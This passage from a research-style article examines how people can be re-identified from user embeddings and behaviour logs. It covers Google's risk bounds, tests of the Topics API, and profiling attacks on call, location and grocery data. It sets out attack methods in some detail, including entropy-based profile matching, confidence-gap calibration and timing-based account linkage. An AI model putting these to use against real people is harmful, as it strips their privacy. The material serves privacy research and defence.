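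Making the vectors better at identifying people also removed information about changes in their behaviour. In the home data, contrastive training on the most distant pairs removed more than 90% of the information of this kind that an untrained encoder retained. A shop that wants to know what Ana needs this month therefore has a reason to avoid such training. Even when the pairs stayed about 20 days apart, lengthening the record from 30 days to its full span removed a third of this information for people living alone. Mahmood and colleagues reversed that smaller loss by also treating other periods of the same person's record as negative pairs, and identification fell only slightly, from 61% to about 58%.

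### What the identity probes leave open

Mahmood and colleagues warn that one of their highest figures is not proof that people stay identifiable over time. A probe on vectors from the oldest part of each record was right about 89% of the time, but all of a participant's vectors came from the same early stretch of data, so the classifier was given the same input repeatedly. They consider another test better evidence, though it used raw histories and so measured the behaviour itself rather than embeddings. The histories moved along with the date of the prediction, and accuracy for people living alone stayed between 61% and 64% even when the history was 180 days old.

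The probes are also easier than most attacks. They are closed-world tests with at most 199 candidates, and the classifier learns from labelled examples of every participant. The encoders had trained on earlier data from the same people, whereas a commercial encoder often processes customers who were not in its training data. With home sensors, the classifier may partly be identifying the home, through its layout or installed devices, rather than the person. One check used only movement data, which rules out gaps in the other sensors as an explanation. Identification accuracy with the contrastive encoder still rose from 48% to 67% as the record grew, though the layout of the home could have contributed.

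The experiments also do not show what happens in much larger models or in logs of purchases and page visits. Nobody seems to have published an identity probe of a commercial next-event encoder, so the 50% in the table is the nearest available figure and may be much too high or too low.

A low score on a linear probe does not by itself show that embeddings are safe from re-identification. In one test, Mahmood and colleagues first subtracted the part of each vector that the person's average behaviour could predict. A linear classifier then identified people living alone from older stretches of their records only 3.6% of the time, close to chance. A small neural network given the same vectors identified them 51% of the time.

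## The view that the risk can be measured and kept low

The first two views disagree about what a user embedding is. On a third view, it is more useful to ask how often an attacker would succeed, given how many people are in the data and how much each record reveals. A company could calculate this rate before releasing anything, and cut back the release until the rate is acceptable.

The main statement of this view is a Google paper, *Measuring Re-identification Risk*, by Carey, Dick and colleagues (2023). They accept that a short vector may seem more private than the history behind it, but warn that "such informal privacy arguments can be incorrect". They propose a way to work out how well the best possible attacker could re-identify people.

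### A table of chances

The framework starts with a table, the matrix **P**. It has a row for each of n people and a column for each of m possible outputs. The entry P[i, o] is the chance that person i produces output o, so every row adds up to 1. Suppose a shop releases one label per customer, drawn at random in proportion to what the customer buys:

| | Baby | Garden | Music |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
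| Ana | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Cleo | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Carey and colleagues consider two tasks for the attacker. In the random-user setting, the attacker sees one output from a person picked at random and has to say whose it is, as a website does when it tries to recognise a single visitor. In the matching setting, the attacker sees one output from every person, in shuffled order, and has to match each one to its owner, as a data broker does when it compares two complete customer tables.

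The most powerful attacker knows all of **P**. A weaker one has seen only one output from each person, perhaps on another website, and must estimate **P** from those. Someone trying to link Ana's sessions is closer to the weaker attacker.

### The limit on the attacker's success

Let A[i, o] be the chance that the attacker names person i after seeing output o. In the random-user setting, the attacker's accuracy is:

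accuracy = (1/n) Σₒ Σᵢ A[i, o] · P[i, o]

The attacker always names somebody, so the A values for each output add up to 1. The inner sum is therefore a weighted average of one column of **P**, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. This gives the central result:

accuracy ≤ (1/n) Σₒ maxᵢ P[i, o]

The largest entries in each column of the shop's table are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. Their sum, 1.8, divided by three people gives a limit of 60%, compared with 33% for guessing. An attacker who knows the table can reach this limit by always naming the person with the largest entry in the column.

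No entry is larger than 1, so the sum is at most m and the accuracy is at most m/n. This cruder version needs only a count of the possible outputs. For a million people and 350 possible topics of interest, it gives:

| Topics observed per person | Possible outputs | Highest possible accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 350 | 0.035% |
| 2 | 122,500 | 12.25% |
| 3 | 42,875,000 | No limit |

Each further topic multiplies the number of possible outputs by 350. With three topics there are more combinations than people, so the bound no longer limits the attacker's accuracy. To guarantee an accuracy below 1% by counting alone, the company would have to allow fewer than 10,000 different outputs, or about 13 bits per person, across everything an attacker might combine. By comparison, the compressed Sberbank vector described earlier had 1,024 bits.

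In the matching setting, the share of people the attacker can expect to match correctly is at most the expected number of distinct outputs divided by n, the number of people. Each distinct output adds at most one expected correct match, because the attacker can't tell apart people who share an output. If 40 people produce the same output, the attacker can expect to match at most one of them correctly.

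An attacker can still do better by seeing everyone's output at once. In an example from the paper, each of two people produces a personal label half the time and a shared label the other half. An attacker who sees one person's output can identify that person 75% of the time. With both outputs, the accuracy rises to 87.5%, because one personal label is enough to identify both people.

### What k-anonymity and differential privacy guarantee

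The same bound can convert older privacy guarantees into a limit on re-identification accuracy. If each of the n people has one fixed output, k-anonymity means that at least k people share each output, so at most n/k outputs are in use. The largest entry for each of these outputs is 1, so the largest entries sum to at most n/k. Dividing by n gives an accuracy of at most 1/k.

That limit covers a single release. Suppose a company sorts a million people into 1,000 groups of 1,000 in March, then regroups them by an unrelated criterion in April. A guess at someone's identity from either label alone would be right 0.1% of the time, but the two labels together have a million combinations, about one per person. Google's advertising proposal FLoC put people with similar interests into cohorts. According to *On the Robustness of Topics API to a Re-Identification Attack* (Jha, Leonardi and colleagues,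 2023), critics pointed out that the sequence of cohorts a person passed through could become an identifier, and Google replaced the proposal.

Local differential privacy is a stricter form of differential privacy in which a random step protects each person's record separately. Any two people must have nearly the same chance of producing any given output:

P[i, o] ≤ e^ε · P[j, o]

The bound holds because the largest entry in each column is at most e^ε times the entry for any one person, say Ben. Ben's entries add up to 1, so the largest entries add up to at most e^ε, and the accuracy is at most e^ε/n.

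With an epsilon of 5 and a million people, re-identification accuracy from one release is at most 0.015%. But epsilons add up when a company releases the same person's data again with fresh randomness. Two releases have a combined epsilon of 10, which raises the limit to 2.2%. Three have a combined epsilon of 15, and since e¹⁵ is about 3.3 million, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits accuracy. A company can avoid this by dividing a fixed total epsilon between its releases, but each release then needs more noise, and the embeddings may not remain useful.

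An empty bound gives no guarantee, but an attack may still fail. Carey and colleagues also show that the risk can be low without either guarantee. In one example, a system has only two outputs. One person always produces the first, another always produces the second, and everyone else produces each with equal probability. The largest entries add up to 2, so the accuracy is at most 2/n, although the system satisfies neither k-anonymity nor any useful level of local differential privacy. The framework can therefore measure the risk in systems designed without a formal guarantee, which probably include most of those in use.

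### Google's tests on songs and browsing topics

Carey and colleagues tried this on a public dataset with the listening records of about a million people. They drew two independent random samples of a few songs from each person's record and tried to link the two. With four songs per person, about 1% of the links were right. Counting outputs would not have guaranteed any protection here, because the dataset has about as many songs as listeners.

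They mainly tested the Topics API, which Google built into the Chrome browser to replace third-party cookies, the small files that let an advertising company recognise the same browser on many websites. Each week, Chrome sorted the sites a person had visited into about 350 topics and kept the top five on the device. When a website requested a topic, Chrome returned one of the five at random or, 5% of the time, a random topic from the whole list. Chrome made this draw independently for each site and returned the same topic to that site all week.

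Two sites that Ana visits every week could each save her topics and compare them. The topics would match in just under a fifth of the weeks. The simplest attack picks the person whose topics match most often. A better one gives more weight to matches on rare topics, much as the Netflix attack did with obscure films. Carey and colleagues proved that this weighting is optimal under certain assumptions. They also trained a neural network on 20 million other users to judge whether two sequences of topics came from the same person.

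They ran the attacks on Topics outputs simulated from the real browsing histories of 10 million people. Because they had only four weeks of data, they divided it into eight overlapping seven-day periods. The neural network was the most accurate, followed closely by the weighted attack, but accuracy was still below 3% after all eight periods.

This measured figure does not guarantee a limit on the risk. No topic has more than about a 19% chance of being the answer in a given week, so the highest probabilities for each topic add up to about 67 for one week, and each further week multiplies that total by 67. For 10 million people, the upper bound on the chance of re-identification is about 0.0007% after one week and 3% after three. After four weeks it exceeds 100% and is no longer useful. From then on, the only evidence that the risk was low is that the attacks tried mostly failed, and Carey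 and colleagues acknowledge that others may find better attacks.

Whether 3% is low depends on the comparison. A random guess would be right once in 10 million tries. At 3%, an attacker who tried to link everybody would make 300,000 correct links and 9.7 million wrong ones, and would need a way to tell them apart.

In *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Release for Topics API Outputs*, Dick, Epasto and colleagues (2025) later repeated two of the attacks on the topics that Chrome had actually assigned to 10 million users. Each attack correctly linked fewer than 1% of people over four weeks, with a newer list of 469 topics.

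### Independent tests of Topics

Researchers outside Google couldn't check these results, which came from private data. In *A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data*, Beugin and McDaniel (2024) used the largest public collection of browsing histories they could find, from German volunteers who had shared five weeks of desktop browsing in 2018. Of these volunteers, 1,207 had enough data. In any given week, at least 93% of them had a unique set of top five topics.

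Beugin and McDaniel simulated two cooperating advertisers using the simple attack, which correctly linked about 2% of people after one observation, 3% after two and 4% after three. They also note that Google changed Topics to favour topics with more commercial value, after advertisers complained that common ones such as news were not very useful. Fewer people share the favoured topics, so they may reveal more about who someone is.

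Jha and colleagues studied a more patient attacker. They used the browsing of 268 volunteers to generate larger artificial populations. In their simulation, two websites each collect a new topic for every visitor each week. Before comparing visitors, the sites discard topics that have appeared only once, since Chrome may have added those at random. They link two profiles only if the remaining topics are identical and no other visitor to either site has the same set.

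With 1,000 visitors per site, the attack correctly linked up to 15–17% of people, and false links were below 0.2%. Without the step that discards rare topics, it always linked fewer than 2%, so the random topics did protect people from an attacker who skipped that step. The attack also needed 20 to 30 weeks, during which the target had to keep visiting both sites. Jha and colleagues calculate that deleting each site's own cookies every ten weeks would have kept the success rate below 2%.

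| Test | People searched | Basis | Observed for | Correctly linked | Random guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carey and colleagues | 10 million | Real histories | 8 overlapping weeks | Under 3% | 0.00001% |
| Dick and colleagues | 10 million | Real Chrome topics | 4 weeks | Under 1% | 0.00001% |
| Beugin and McDaniel | 1,207 | Real histories | 3 observations | 4% | 0.08% |
| Jha and colleagues | 1,000 | Simulated from 268 people | 20–30 weeks | 15–17% | 0.1% |

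Dick and colleagues attribute the wide range of published estimates to differences in the size and type of the data. This explanation seems largely right, and it means the percentages aren't directly comparable. But a large candidate pool protects people only if the attacker has to search all of it. A small website has far fewer than 10 million visitors, and Jha and colleagues point out that an attacker could narrow the search by region, time zone or browser. In their simulations with 100,000 visitors, 35–42% had a unique set of topics after 25 weeks.

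The researchers also disagree about how stable people's interests are. Google's researchers assume in their optimal attack that a person's top five interests in one week have no bearing on the next week's. Beugin and McDaniel object that about half of their volunteers kept at least three of the five from one week to the next. Google's later data supports their objection. Dick and colleagues report that sport was in the top five 18.3% of the time, and in two consecutive weeks 11.7% of the time. If the weeks were unrelated, the second figure would be 3.4%.

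The assumption probably did little harm in Google's short tests, because a website saw only one of the five topics each week, and the neural network did little better without the assumption. Stable interests matter much more over half a year, since the attacker can wait for them to reappear. The simulation by Jha and colleagues, by contrast, keeps each person's interests fixed throughout, which makes linking easier than it would be in practice.

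### What became of Topics

Topics failed for reasons other than these results. Google decided to leave third-party cookies in Chrome, which removed advertisers' main reason to use a replacement. Google's *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* cites low adoption as a reason for retiring Topics and most of the related projects. Xiao (2025), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, the Chrome team's notice to developers, put the use of Topics at about 13% of page loads, mostly because of a few advertising scripts that appear on many sites. By June 2026 its use had fallen to 4.9%, and the team proposed removing the underlying code in Chrome 152.

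Cookies link a person's visits by design, without guessing. Google withdrew a system with a measured linking rate of a few percent but kept cookies in Chrome, where the rate is close to 100% for users who accept them.

### Where the framework stops short

The framework has not yet been extended to the embeddings that companies use. Carey and colleagues present embeddings as the motivation for their work, but their theory covers only a finite list of possible outputs. They expect it to extend to continuous vectors but leave that to future research.

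An ordinary encoder has no random step, so if Ana's March log gives a vector that nobody else has, her row contains a single 1 in a column of her own. If the same is true of everyone, the largest entries add up to n and the bound is 100%. A more informative table would contain the chance that Ana's April log leads to each possible vector, but the company has only one April log per person from which to estimate those chances. In practice, it would have to run attacks and measure how often they succeed. These tests give only a lower bound on the risk.

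The upper bounds also require **P** to account for everything the attacker knows. Carey and colleagues call this a closed world, which is not the usual sense of the term, though their tests are closed-world in the usual sense too. If the attacker also knows Ana's postcode or phone model, the calculated limit may be too low. Carey and colleagues suggest that the assumption is most realistic inside a company that controls and records what its employees can see. Their method might therefore be better suited to checking insider access than to deciding whether to release vectors to partners.

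Even a correct average can hide people at high risk. Suppose that 1,000 people in a million each have an output that nobody else produces, and the other 999,000 all share one. The bound is 1,001 outputs divided by a million people, or about 0.1%, yet an attacker who knows the table would identify those 1,000 people every time. Beugin and McDaniel, following an earlier analysis by Martin Thomson of Mozilla, criticise Google for publishing averages without showing how the risk varies between users. In their own test, the attack singled out 4% of people after three observations but made no progress towards identifying about 90%.

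Google's figures also suggest that the risk is uneven. Carey and colleagues estimate that the topics one site sees reveal about 1.1 bits per week about the topics the other site sees. Over eight weeks that adds up to roughly 9 bits, enough to narrow 10 million people down to about 24,000. If everyone's topics were equally revealing, even a 1% success rate would be impossible, so the correct links must come from people, or from chance draws of rare topics, that revealed much more than average.

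Guarantees that hold for every person avoid this problem. If epsilon is 5 and an attacker starts with a million equally likely candidates, a single release can never make the attacker more than 0.015% sure that an output is Ana's, however unusual her habits are. A measured average doesn't give her this assurance, which people with rare and stable interests have the most reason to want.

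## How often people can be recognised from later behaviour

No one has yet proved a formal limit on how often people can be linked through user embeddings, so the best evidence comes from attacks that researchers have run on real behaviour logs. The most relevant are profiling attacks, which recognise people by habits learned from a different period. In two studies of tens or hundreds of thousands of people, the closest candidate was the right person between 15% and 79% of the time, depending on the data.

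### Phone calls and texts

In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) used 35 weeks of call and text records from 43,606 subscribers of a mobile operator. Each record gives the time, direction, type (call or text) and, for calls, duration. The attacker has the first 15 weeks as a pseudonymous dataset, plus one later week of records about a known target, and has to find that target in the dataset. The people in the later records have different pseudonyms, so the attacker can't find the target by looking for the same contacts. An attacker faces much the same problem when a company changes its customers' pseudonyms at intervals, as in the smart-meter study mentioned earlier.

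The attack starts by computing statistics for each person's week, such as the number of contacts, the time between calls, and the share of contacts who account for 80% of the interactions. A neural network condenses these into a vector, and it can also take in the same statistics for the person's contacts. Creţu and colleagues trained it with the triplet loss described earlier. The attacker then compares the target's vector with everybody's vector from the last week of the dataset and picks the nearest. With a gap of one week, the results were:

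| Records the attacker uses | Right person first | In the top 10 | In the top 100 | First, with 13 to 20 weeks of records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The target's own | 14.7% | 34.7% | 61.9% | 19.4% |
| Also those of the target's contacts | 52.4% | 77.2% | 92.4% | 66.0% |
| Also those of the contacts' contacts | 56.7% | 81.7% | 94.6% | 69.3% |

A random guess would be right 0.002% of the time. For the last column, the attacker repeated the search for each later week and chose the candidate who ranked first most often.

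The 52.4% is the study's best-known result, but the 14.7% is probably a better guide to most user embeddings. A shop computes Ana's vector from her own log and, unlike a phone company or messaging service, has no record of what her friends do. The 14.7% could still be too low for a shop, because a list of calls doesn't include what was said, whereas a shop knows which products Ana looked at.

Accuracy fell as the gap grew. After 20 weeks the attack still identified 24.3% of people when it used their contacts' records, and 5.8% when it used only their own. It did visibly worse at gaps of 8, 11, 12 and 17 weeks, and Creţu and colleagues later found that each of those weeks contained a national holiday. The network had apparently learned people's ordinary weekly routine, which a holiday interrupts.

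The attack worked almost as well on people the network hadn't seen in training. In a separate comparison, it recognised 61.5% of people when both the people and the weeks were new to the network, and 62.2% when only the weeks were new. This matters for commercial encoders, which often process customers who joined after training. The identity probes on home-sensor data described earlier couldn't test this, because their classifiers had labelled examples of every participant.

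Creţu and colleagues also tried the attack on Bluetooth records from the phones of 587 university students over four weeks. The records show who was near whom and when, which is roughly what contact-tracing apps collected during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using only the students' direct contacts, the attack ranked the right person first 26.4% of the time and in the top ten 60.1%.

### Locations and grocery orders

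Tournier and de Montjoye (2022), in *Expanding the attack surface*, got higher recognition rates with a simpler method. Their larger dataset covers about 500,000 mobile phone users. Each data point gives the hour of a call or text and the antenna that handled it, and the average person has about 51 points a week. The attacker knows a person's movements over five weeks and searches for that person in data from the previous ten weeks.

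Their profiles are statistical and don't come from a neural network. A profile is a set of histograms, for example the share of a person's data points at each antenna or at each time of day. To compare two histograms X and Y, the method asks how much more uncertain things become when they are mixed:

d(X, Y) = H(λX + (1 − λ)Y) − [λH(X) + (1 − λ)H(Y)]

H is the entropy, which is low when a person's activity is concentrated in a few places or hours and high when it is spread out. λ sets the proportions of the mixture. Suppose that in March Ana makes 80% of her purchases in the evening and 20% in the morning, and in April 70% and 30%. A stranger makes 20% in the evening and 80% in the morning. With λ at one half, the distance between Ana's two months is about 0.01 bits, and the distance between her March and the stranger's month is about 0.28 bits.

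The full method adds up such distances over several histograms. Training only has to find λ and a weight for each histogram, and 10,000 people were enough for that. Tournier and de Montjoye then ran the attack on people outside the training group. It ranked the right person first for 79% of targets, in the top ten for 93% and in the top 50 for 97.5%.

They repeated the test on a year of online grocery orders from the delivery company Instacart, and this is the closest published experiment to Ana's shop. They profiled customers by their typical purchases and again gave the attacker information only from a different period. Among 85,000 people, the attack ranked the right person first 65% of the time, even though the average customer ordered only about once a fortnight.

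The grocery attack's success rate rose more slowly as more candidates were considered, reaching 74% within the top ten and 80% within the top 50. A fifth of shoppers were therefore not among the 50 nearest candidates, compared with 2.5% of phone users. Tournier and de Montjoye suggest several reasons: the orders are sparse, many people buy whatever the website shows first, and online grocery shopping may be less of a habit than travelling between home and work.

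These results show that location and purchase logs contain enough information about stable habits to identify most people, but they don't show that a user embedding preserves it. A histogram can have thousands of entries, and an encoder that outputs a few hundred numbers may discard the unusual ones. But a neural encoder can also learn combinations of habits that separate histograms miss. Tournier and de Montjoye expect learned representations to make profiling more accurate eventually, but they are unsure how well such representations would work on sparse data.

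In both tests, the attacker's information also came from the same source as the dataset. This resembles a company linking its own old and new pseudonyms, but the figures are a weaker guide to matches between different services.

### What happens when the locations are noisy

Adding noise is a common way to protect location data. Tournier and de Montjoye tested geo-indistinguishability, a technique inspired by differential privacy that moves every recorded point by a random distance in a random direction. They added noise to the dataset but not to the attacker's own information.

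| Average shift | 95% of points move less than | Right person first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | – | 79% |
| 100 m | 237 m | 78% |
| 600 m | 1,432 m | 71% |
| 2,000 m | 4,744 m | 59% |

Published work typically uses shifts of 100 to 600 metres. The average New York zip code has about the same area as a circle with a radius of 1,300 metres. At the strongest setting in the table, many points would therefore land in the wrong neighbourhood, but the attack still found more than half of the targets.

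This is probably because each point gets fresh noise. If Ana makes 20 calls from home, the noisy points scatter around her home, and the scatter looks much the same from month to month. The attacker can also train on noisy data and learn which histograms remain useful despite the noise. Noise affected older profiling methods more. The new method's lead over the best of them grew from 13.6 percentage points on clean data to 26.9 points at an average shift of 2,000 metres.

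Tournier and de Montjoye didn't test noise that always moves a given true place to the same false one, and they left k-anonymity for later work. Their experiment is therefore evidence against adding independent noise to each event, but it doesn't show how well other kinds of blurring would work.

### Unique is not the same as recognisable

Many widely quoted figures measure whether records are unique, which is an easier condition to meet than recognition. A record is unique if nobody else in the dataset has the same one. Recognising its owner later also requires their behaviour to stay similar enough to match the record.

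The largest study of app use measures only whether each person's list of apps is unique. Sekara, Alessandretti and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage*, examined which apps 3.5 million people in 33 countries used over a year. The complete list was unique for 99.7% of people. An attacker who knew four random apps from each person's list could single out 21.8% of people, and one who knew the four least popular apps could single out 91.2%. Sekara and colleagues consider both kinds of attacker unrealistic, and treat the first as a baseline and the second as an upper bound.

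They also found that people's app lists change steadily. The average person used 23 apps in a month but 76 over the year. Lists were more unique in June, July and August, when people turned to apps for travel, weather and sport. But unusual behaviour that makes a record more unique can also make its owner harder to recognise later. A travel app that makes Ana unique in July doesn't help find her in October if she has stopped using it. Consistent with this, the phone study found that recognition got worse in holiday weeks.

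Bird, Segall and Lopatka (2020), in *Replication*, recorded the web browsing of 51,977 Firefox users for a week, paused for a week, and then recorded another week. Each user's profile showed which websites they had visited, but not how often. Of the distinct profiles based on a list of popular sites, 99% belonged to a single user, which works out at about 93% of all users.

Recognition was much less certain and depended on how many sites people visited. Bird and colleagues could re-identify about half of the users who visited at least 50 different sites, and more than 80% of those who visited at least 150. However, fewer than 7% of the users visited more than 150 sites, and about 41% visited 25 or fewer.

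In *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web*, by Oliveira, Yang and colleagues (2025), a list of someone's four most visited sites was unique for 95% of 2,148 German internet users. The "re-identification" test described earlier checked whether a person's list stayed the same a few hours later. It didn't compare people with each other, so it couldn't produce a false match. Oliveira and colleagues don't claim that the lists stay the same for longer than a few hours.

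| Study | Data | Unique in the dataset | Recognised later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sekara and colleagues | App use, 3.5 million people | 99.7% of full-year lists | Not tested |
| Bird and colleagues | Browsing, 51,977 people | 99% of distinct profiles | About 50% of people with 50 or more sites, over 80% with 150 or more |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Browsing, 2,148 people | 95%, from four sites | 60–90% had an identical list a few hours later |

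Single GPS trips give an attacker a harder starting point than the data in the phone and grocery studies, where a pseudonym already links weeks of one person's records. The trips have no pseudonyms, so the attacker tries to sort them by person, using assumptions about how city residents move from day to day. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks* (2025) describes such an attack and evaluates a common obfuscation technique against it. A perfect attack would link all of a person's trips without revealing who that person is.

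### Recent tests on clicks and purchases

*Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing* (Elsaghbini, Fahs and colleagues, 2026), the newest clickstream test, used the same German browsing data to test whether a classifier could identify the user behind a single short session. The best neural network identified the correct user, out of 2,140 people, for 89.8% of sessions. A version that first compressed each session into a smaller vector reached 80.7%, the result most relevant to embeddings.

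Neither figure measures recognition at a later date. Elsaghbini and colleagues split the sessions randomly between training and testing, so a test session could come from just before or after a session used in training. They also ended a session after two seconds without activity and kept only the first 50 sessions per person. With a longer limit of 30 seconds, the average user in this data has about 33 sessions a day. The two-second limit would produce at least as many, so 50 sessions would cover less than two days of an average user's browsing.

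The network also received demographic details, which stay the same across a person's sessions, and it may have relied partly on how particular pages load. Elsaghbini and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call the figure an upper bound.

Nobody seems to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 that tries to recognise people from later purchases or from a production system's embeddings. *Encoded but Exposed* identifies individual users by matching a few known ratings that are also in the dataset, rather than by using later behaviour. The 2022 grocery experiment remains the best evidence on purchases, and the home-sensor probes are the best evidence on embeddings themselves. It is unknown how often someone could be recognised months later from a bank's or shop's real embeddings.

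### What raises and lowers the rate

Recognition becomes less accurate as the number of candidates grows, but the size of the drop varies widely. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) presents a formula that predicts accuracy in a large population from results in smaller ones. Its two parameters describe how much identifying information people's records contain on average and how unevenly that information is distributed. In one of the paper's examples, a technique is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000, and the formula predicts 21% among 10,000.

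Rocher and colleagues applied the formula to the phone attack that uses only direct contacts and found that accuracy drops quickly once there are more than 100 to 1,000 candidates. By contrast, they estimate that a face-recognition system could pick the right person out of everyone on Earth from a single photograph 62% of the time. For machine-learning techniques, the formula's predictions for a population ten times larger were typically off by about 10 percentage points. A good result from a few hundred volunteers is therefore weak evidence of how well a technique would work on a company's millions of customers, unless the researchers also show how accuracy changes with the number of people.

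The location attack seems to lose less accuracy as the dataset grows. Tournier and de Montjoye found that its accuracy fell only slowly as they added people, and that each further addition lowered it less. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, estimate that four known places and times would single out 93% of people even in a dataset of 60 million. The minimum they could prove was 22%, which rose to 87% with a fifth place and time.

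What the attacker knows can matter more than the number of people in the dataset. In *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior*, an earlier version of the app study, Sekara, Mones and Jonsson (2018) compared samples of different sizes. With five randomly chosen apps, the share of unique people fell from 46% among 1 million to 32% among 3.5 million. With the five least popular apps, it fell only from 97% to 93%. They extrapolated the latter share to 75–80% among 35 million people, with a lot of uncertainty.

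Longer records help the attacker, with diminishing returns. In the phone study, adding weeks of records about the target and the target's contacts raised accuracy from 52.4% to 66.0%, but most of the gain came in the first eight weeks. After 16 weeks, more records made the attack slightly less accurate, probably because the extra weeks were further in time from the dataset and people had changed.

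The identification rate falls gradually over time. In the location attack, it fell by about 0.9 percentage points for each week between the dataset and the attacker's information, which implies roughly 71% after nine weeks. In the phone attack, it fell by about 1.5 points a week. Some of that difference may arise because the attacker had five weeks of information in the location test and one in the phone test. Neither result extends to a full year, so they don't show how many people an old vector would still identify after they change jobs or move.

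Some people are much easier to recognise than others, especially those with regular habits. Tournier and de Montjoye repeated the location attack with different time gaps and recognised about three-quarters of people in at least half of the attempts. The people they recognised more easily visited more distinct places (a median of 30, compared with 21) but stayed within a slightly smaller area. This suggests that people with varied but stable routines are the easiest to recognise. In the phone study, Creţu and colleagues recognised 38% of subscribers more often than they would have if everyone had been equally easy to find. Subscribers with more calls and texts, both overall and per contact, were among the easiest.

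### When the target may not be in the data

These rates come mostly from closed-world tests, which assume that the person is in the data. A company often can't assume that about an unknown visitor, so it needs a threshold for accepting a match.

Suppose a company compares a visitor's vector with those of a million customers, and its threshold wrongly accepts a stranger once in 100,000 comparisons. That sounds strict. If the visitor is Ana and her own stored vector passes, so do about ten others:

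999,999 × 1/100,000 ≈ 10

The company gets about ten wrong matches for each right one, so each match has about a 9% chance of being Ana. If Ana isn't a customer, all the matches are wrong. To get one wrong match for every ten right ones, the company would need a false-match rate of one in 10 million, even if every visitor were a customer and every true match passed.

The same arithmetic can make a weak attack look strong. Creţu and colleagues also tested whether their method could tell if two records came from the same person. It recognised 99% of true pairs and wrongly accepted 5% of false ones. At that rate, comparing one person's record with those of 43,605 strangers would produce about 2,180 false matches. An older method, with some of their features added, recognised 82% of true pairs at the same false-match rate but ranked the right person first only 8.3% of the time.

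Tournier and de Montjoye have a good reply to the objection. Their attack doesn't have to accept every candidate below a fixed distance. It looks at how much closer the best candidate is than the second best:

s = d(target, second best) − d(target, best)

If Ana's nearest candidate is at a distance of 0.10 and the next is at 0.11, the attacker has little reason to prefer the first, but the match is much more convincing if the next is at 0.40. The attacker can use this gap to estimate the probability that a match is correct by splitting the dataset's records into two periods and matching people between them. Each person has the same pseudonym in both periods, so the attacker can check which matches are right and find how large the gap must be for 95% of them to be correct.

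To allow for absent targets, the attacker estimates the chance that a target is in the data, perhaps from the company's market share. The attacker then deletes the matching record for some people during this calibration, so that the score also learns what a search for a missing person looks like. Tournier and de Montjoye tested the result on new targets, some of whom really were absent. Among matches that the attacker believed to be more than 95% certain, this many were wrong:

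| Chance that the target is in the data | Wrong matches, locations | Wrong matches, groceries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| 75% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 3.3% | 4.3% |

The confidence score therefore roughly matched how often the matches were correct, even when half the targets were missing. An attacker can use it to discard doubtful matches and keep a smaller set that is mostly right. This makes a low average success rate less reassuring, because someone who can link only a few percent of people still has a usable list if the score shows which links are likely to be correct.

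In the tests, the target has at least a 50% chance of being in the data, but the chance would be lower in many real searches. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker uses a score to decide which matches to accept, and accepts one for 60% of the targets who are in the data, always the right one, and for 3% of those who aren't. About 5% of the accepted matches are wrong if half the targets are present, but 83% are wrong if only one in a hundred is. An attacker who calibrated the score for the first case and used it in the second would still think that about 95% of the accepted matches were right.

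How well the reply works therefore depends on who is searching. A shop that gives its regular customers new pseudonyms each month can expect most of them to be in last month's data, and it has plenty of old records for calibration. An advertiser trying to recognise a passing visitor often knows much less about whether that person is in its database.

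## Whether a match can cross services and reach a name

Ana also has an account with a streaming service. The shop and the streaming service each hold an embedding of her, under different pseudonyms and from different encoders. Matching these two embeddings is harder than recognising her within either service.

One obstacle is that the two logs describe different things. A cot mattress, for example, has no counterpart in a film catalogue. Only indirect signals carry over, such as the hours when Ana is online or an interest in gardening that also affects what she watches.

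The other obstacle would remain even if both companies recorded identical events. Training determines how similar people's vectors are to each other, but usually not which direction stands for which habit. If **Q** rotates the whole space, then for any two vectors **a** and **b**:

(**Qa**) · (**Qb**) = **a** · **b**

Rotating all of an encoder's vectors together doesn't change the similarities between them, so it doesn't change any loss that depends only on those similarities. Two training runs can therefore produce equally good embeddings with different orientations. If the shop's encoder puts Ana at (1, 0) and the streaming service's encoder puts her at (0, 1), the cosine similarity between her two vectors is 0, even though both may represent her correctly.

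### What can make two services comparable

The simplest way to match users across services is a shared encoder, which puts all their embeddings in the same space. Large companies already want this for their own products. *Mosaic* (2026) describes user embeddings that Meta trains separately and then reuses in many rankers, the models that decide what each part of an app shows. Such an embedding can suit some rankers badly, so Meta trains one of its encoders together with a copy of the ranker it will serve. Meta can recognise its own account holders without any of this, but if several companies used one encoder, as the proposed Agentic Audiences standard would allow, they could compare their users' embeddings directly.

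A public text model can have a similar effect without any agreement between companies. The film attack in *Encoded but Exposed* worked because the attacker could run public descriptions through the same text encoder the service used. Suppose a garden centre and a streaming service each averaged vectors from the same public model over the items each customer bought or watched. The vector for a climbing rose would probably be close to the vector for a gardening programme, and people who like gardening would have vectors close to each other. That might be enough to find Ana's interests at both services, but nobody seems to have tested whether it can single her out from other people who share them.

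Two services may also record the same event. *Correlation-Attention Masked Temporal Transformer for User Identity Linkage Using Heterogeneous Mobility Data* (2025) links accounts on different platforms through check-ins (records of a place and time). The model uses places and times that occur together in both accounts and doesn't need anything the users wrote.

Timing alone may be enough to link a person's accounts on different websites. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Trails?*, consider an attacker who knows the target's account on one website and holds a web tracker's pseudonymous log, which contains only times and domain names. The attacker uses the times of the target's public posts to find pseudonyms that were active on that site at those moments, then looks for accounts on a second website that posted when those pseudonyms were active there.

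A rough calculation shows why a few posts could go a long way. Suppose the tracker follows 100,000 visitors to the first website, and each stranger has a 1 in 100 chance of being active there at the time of any given post. After three posts, the expected number of strangers who still fit is:

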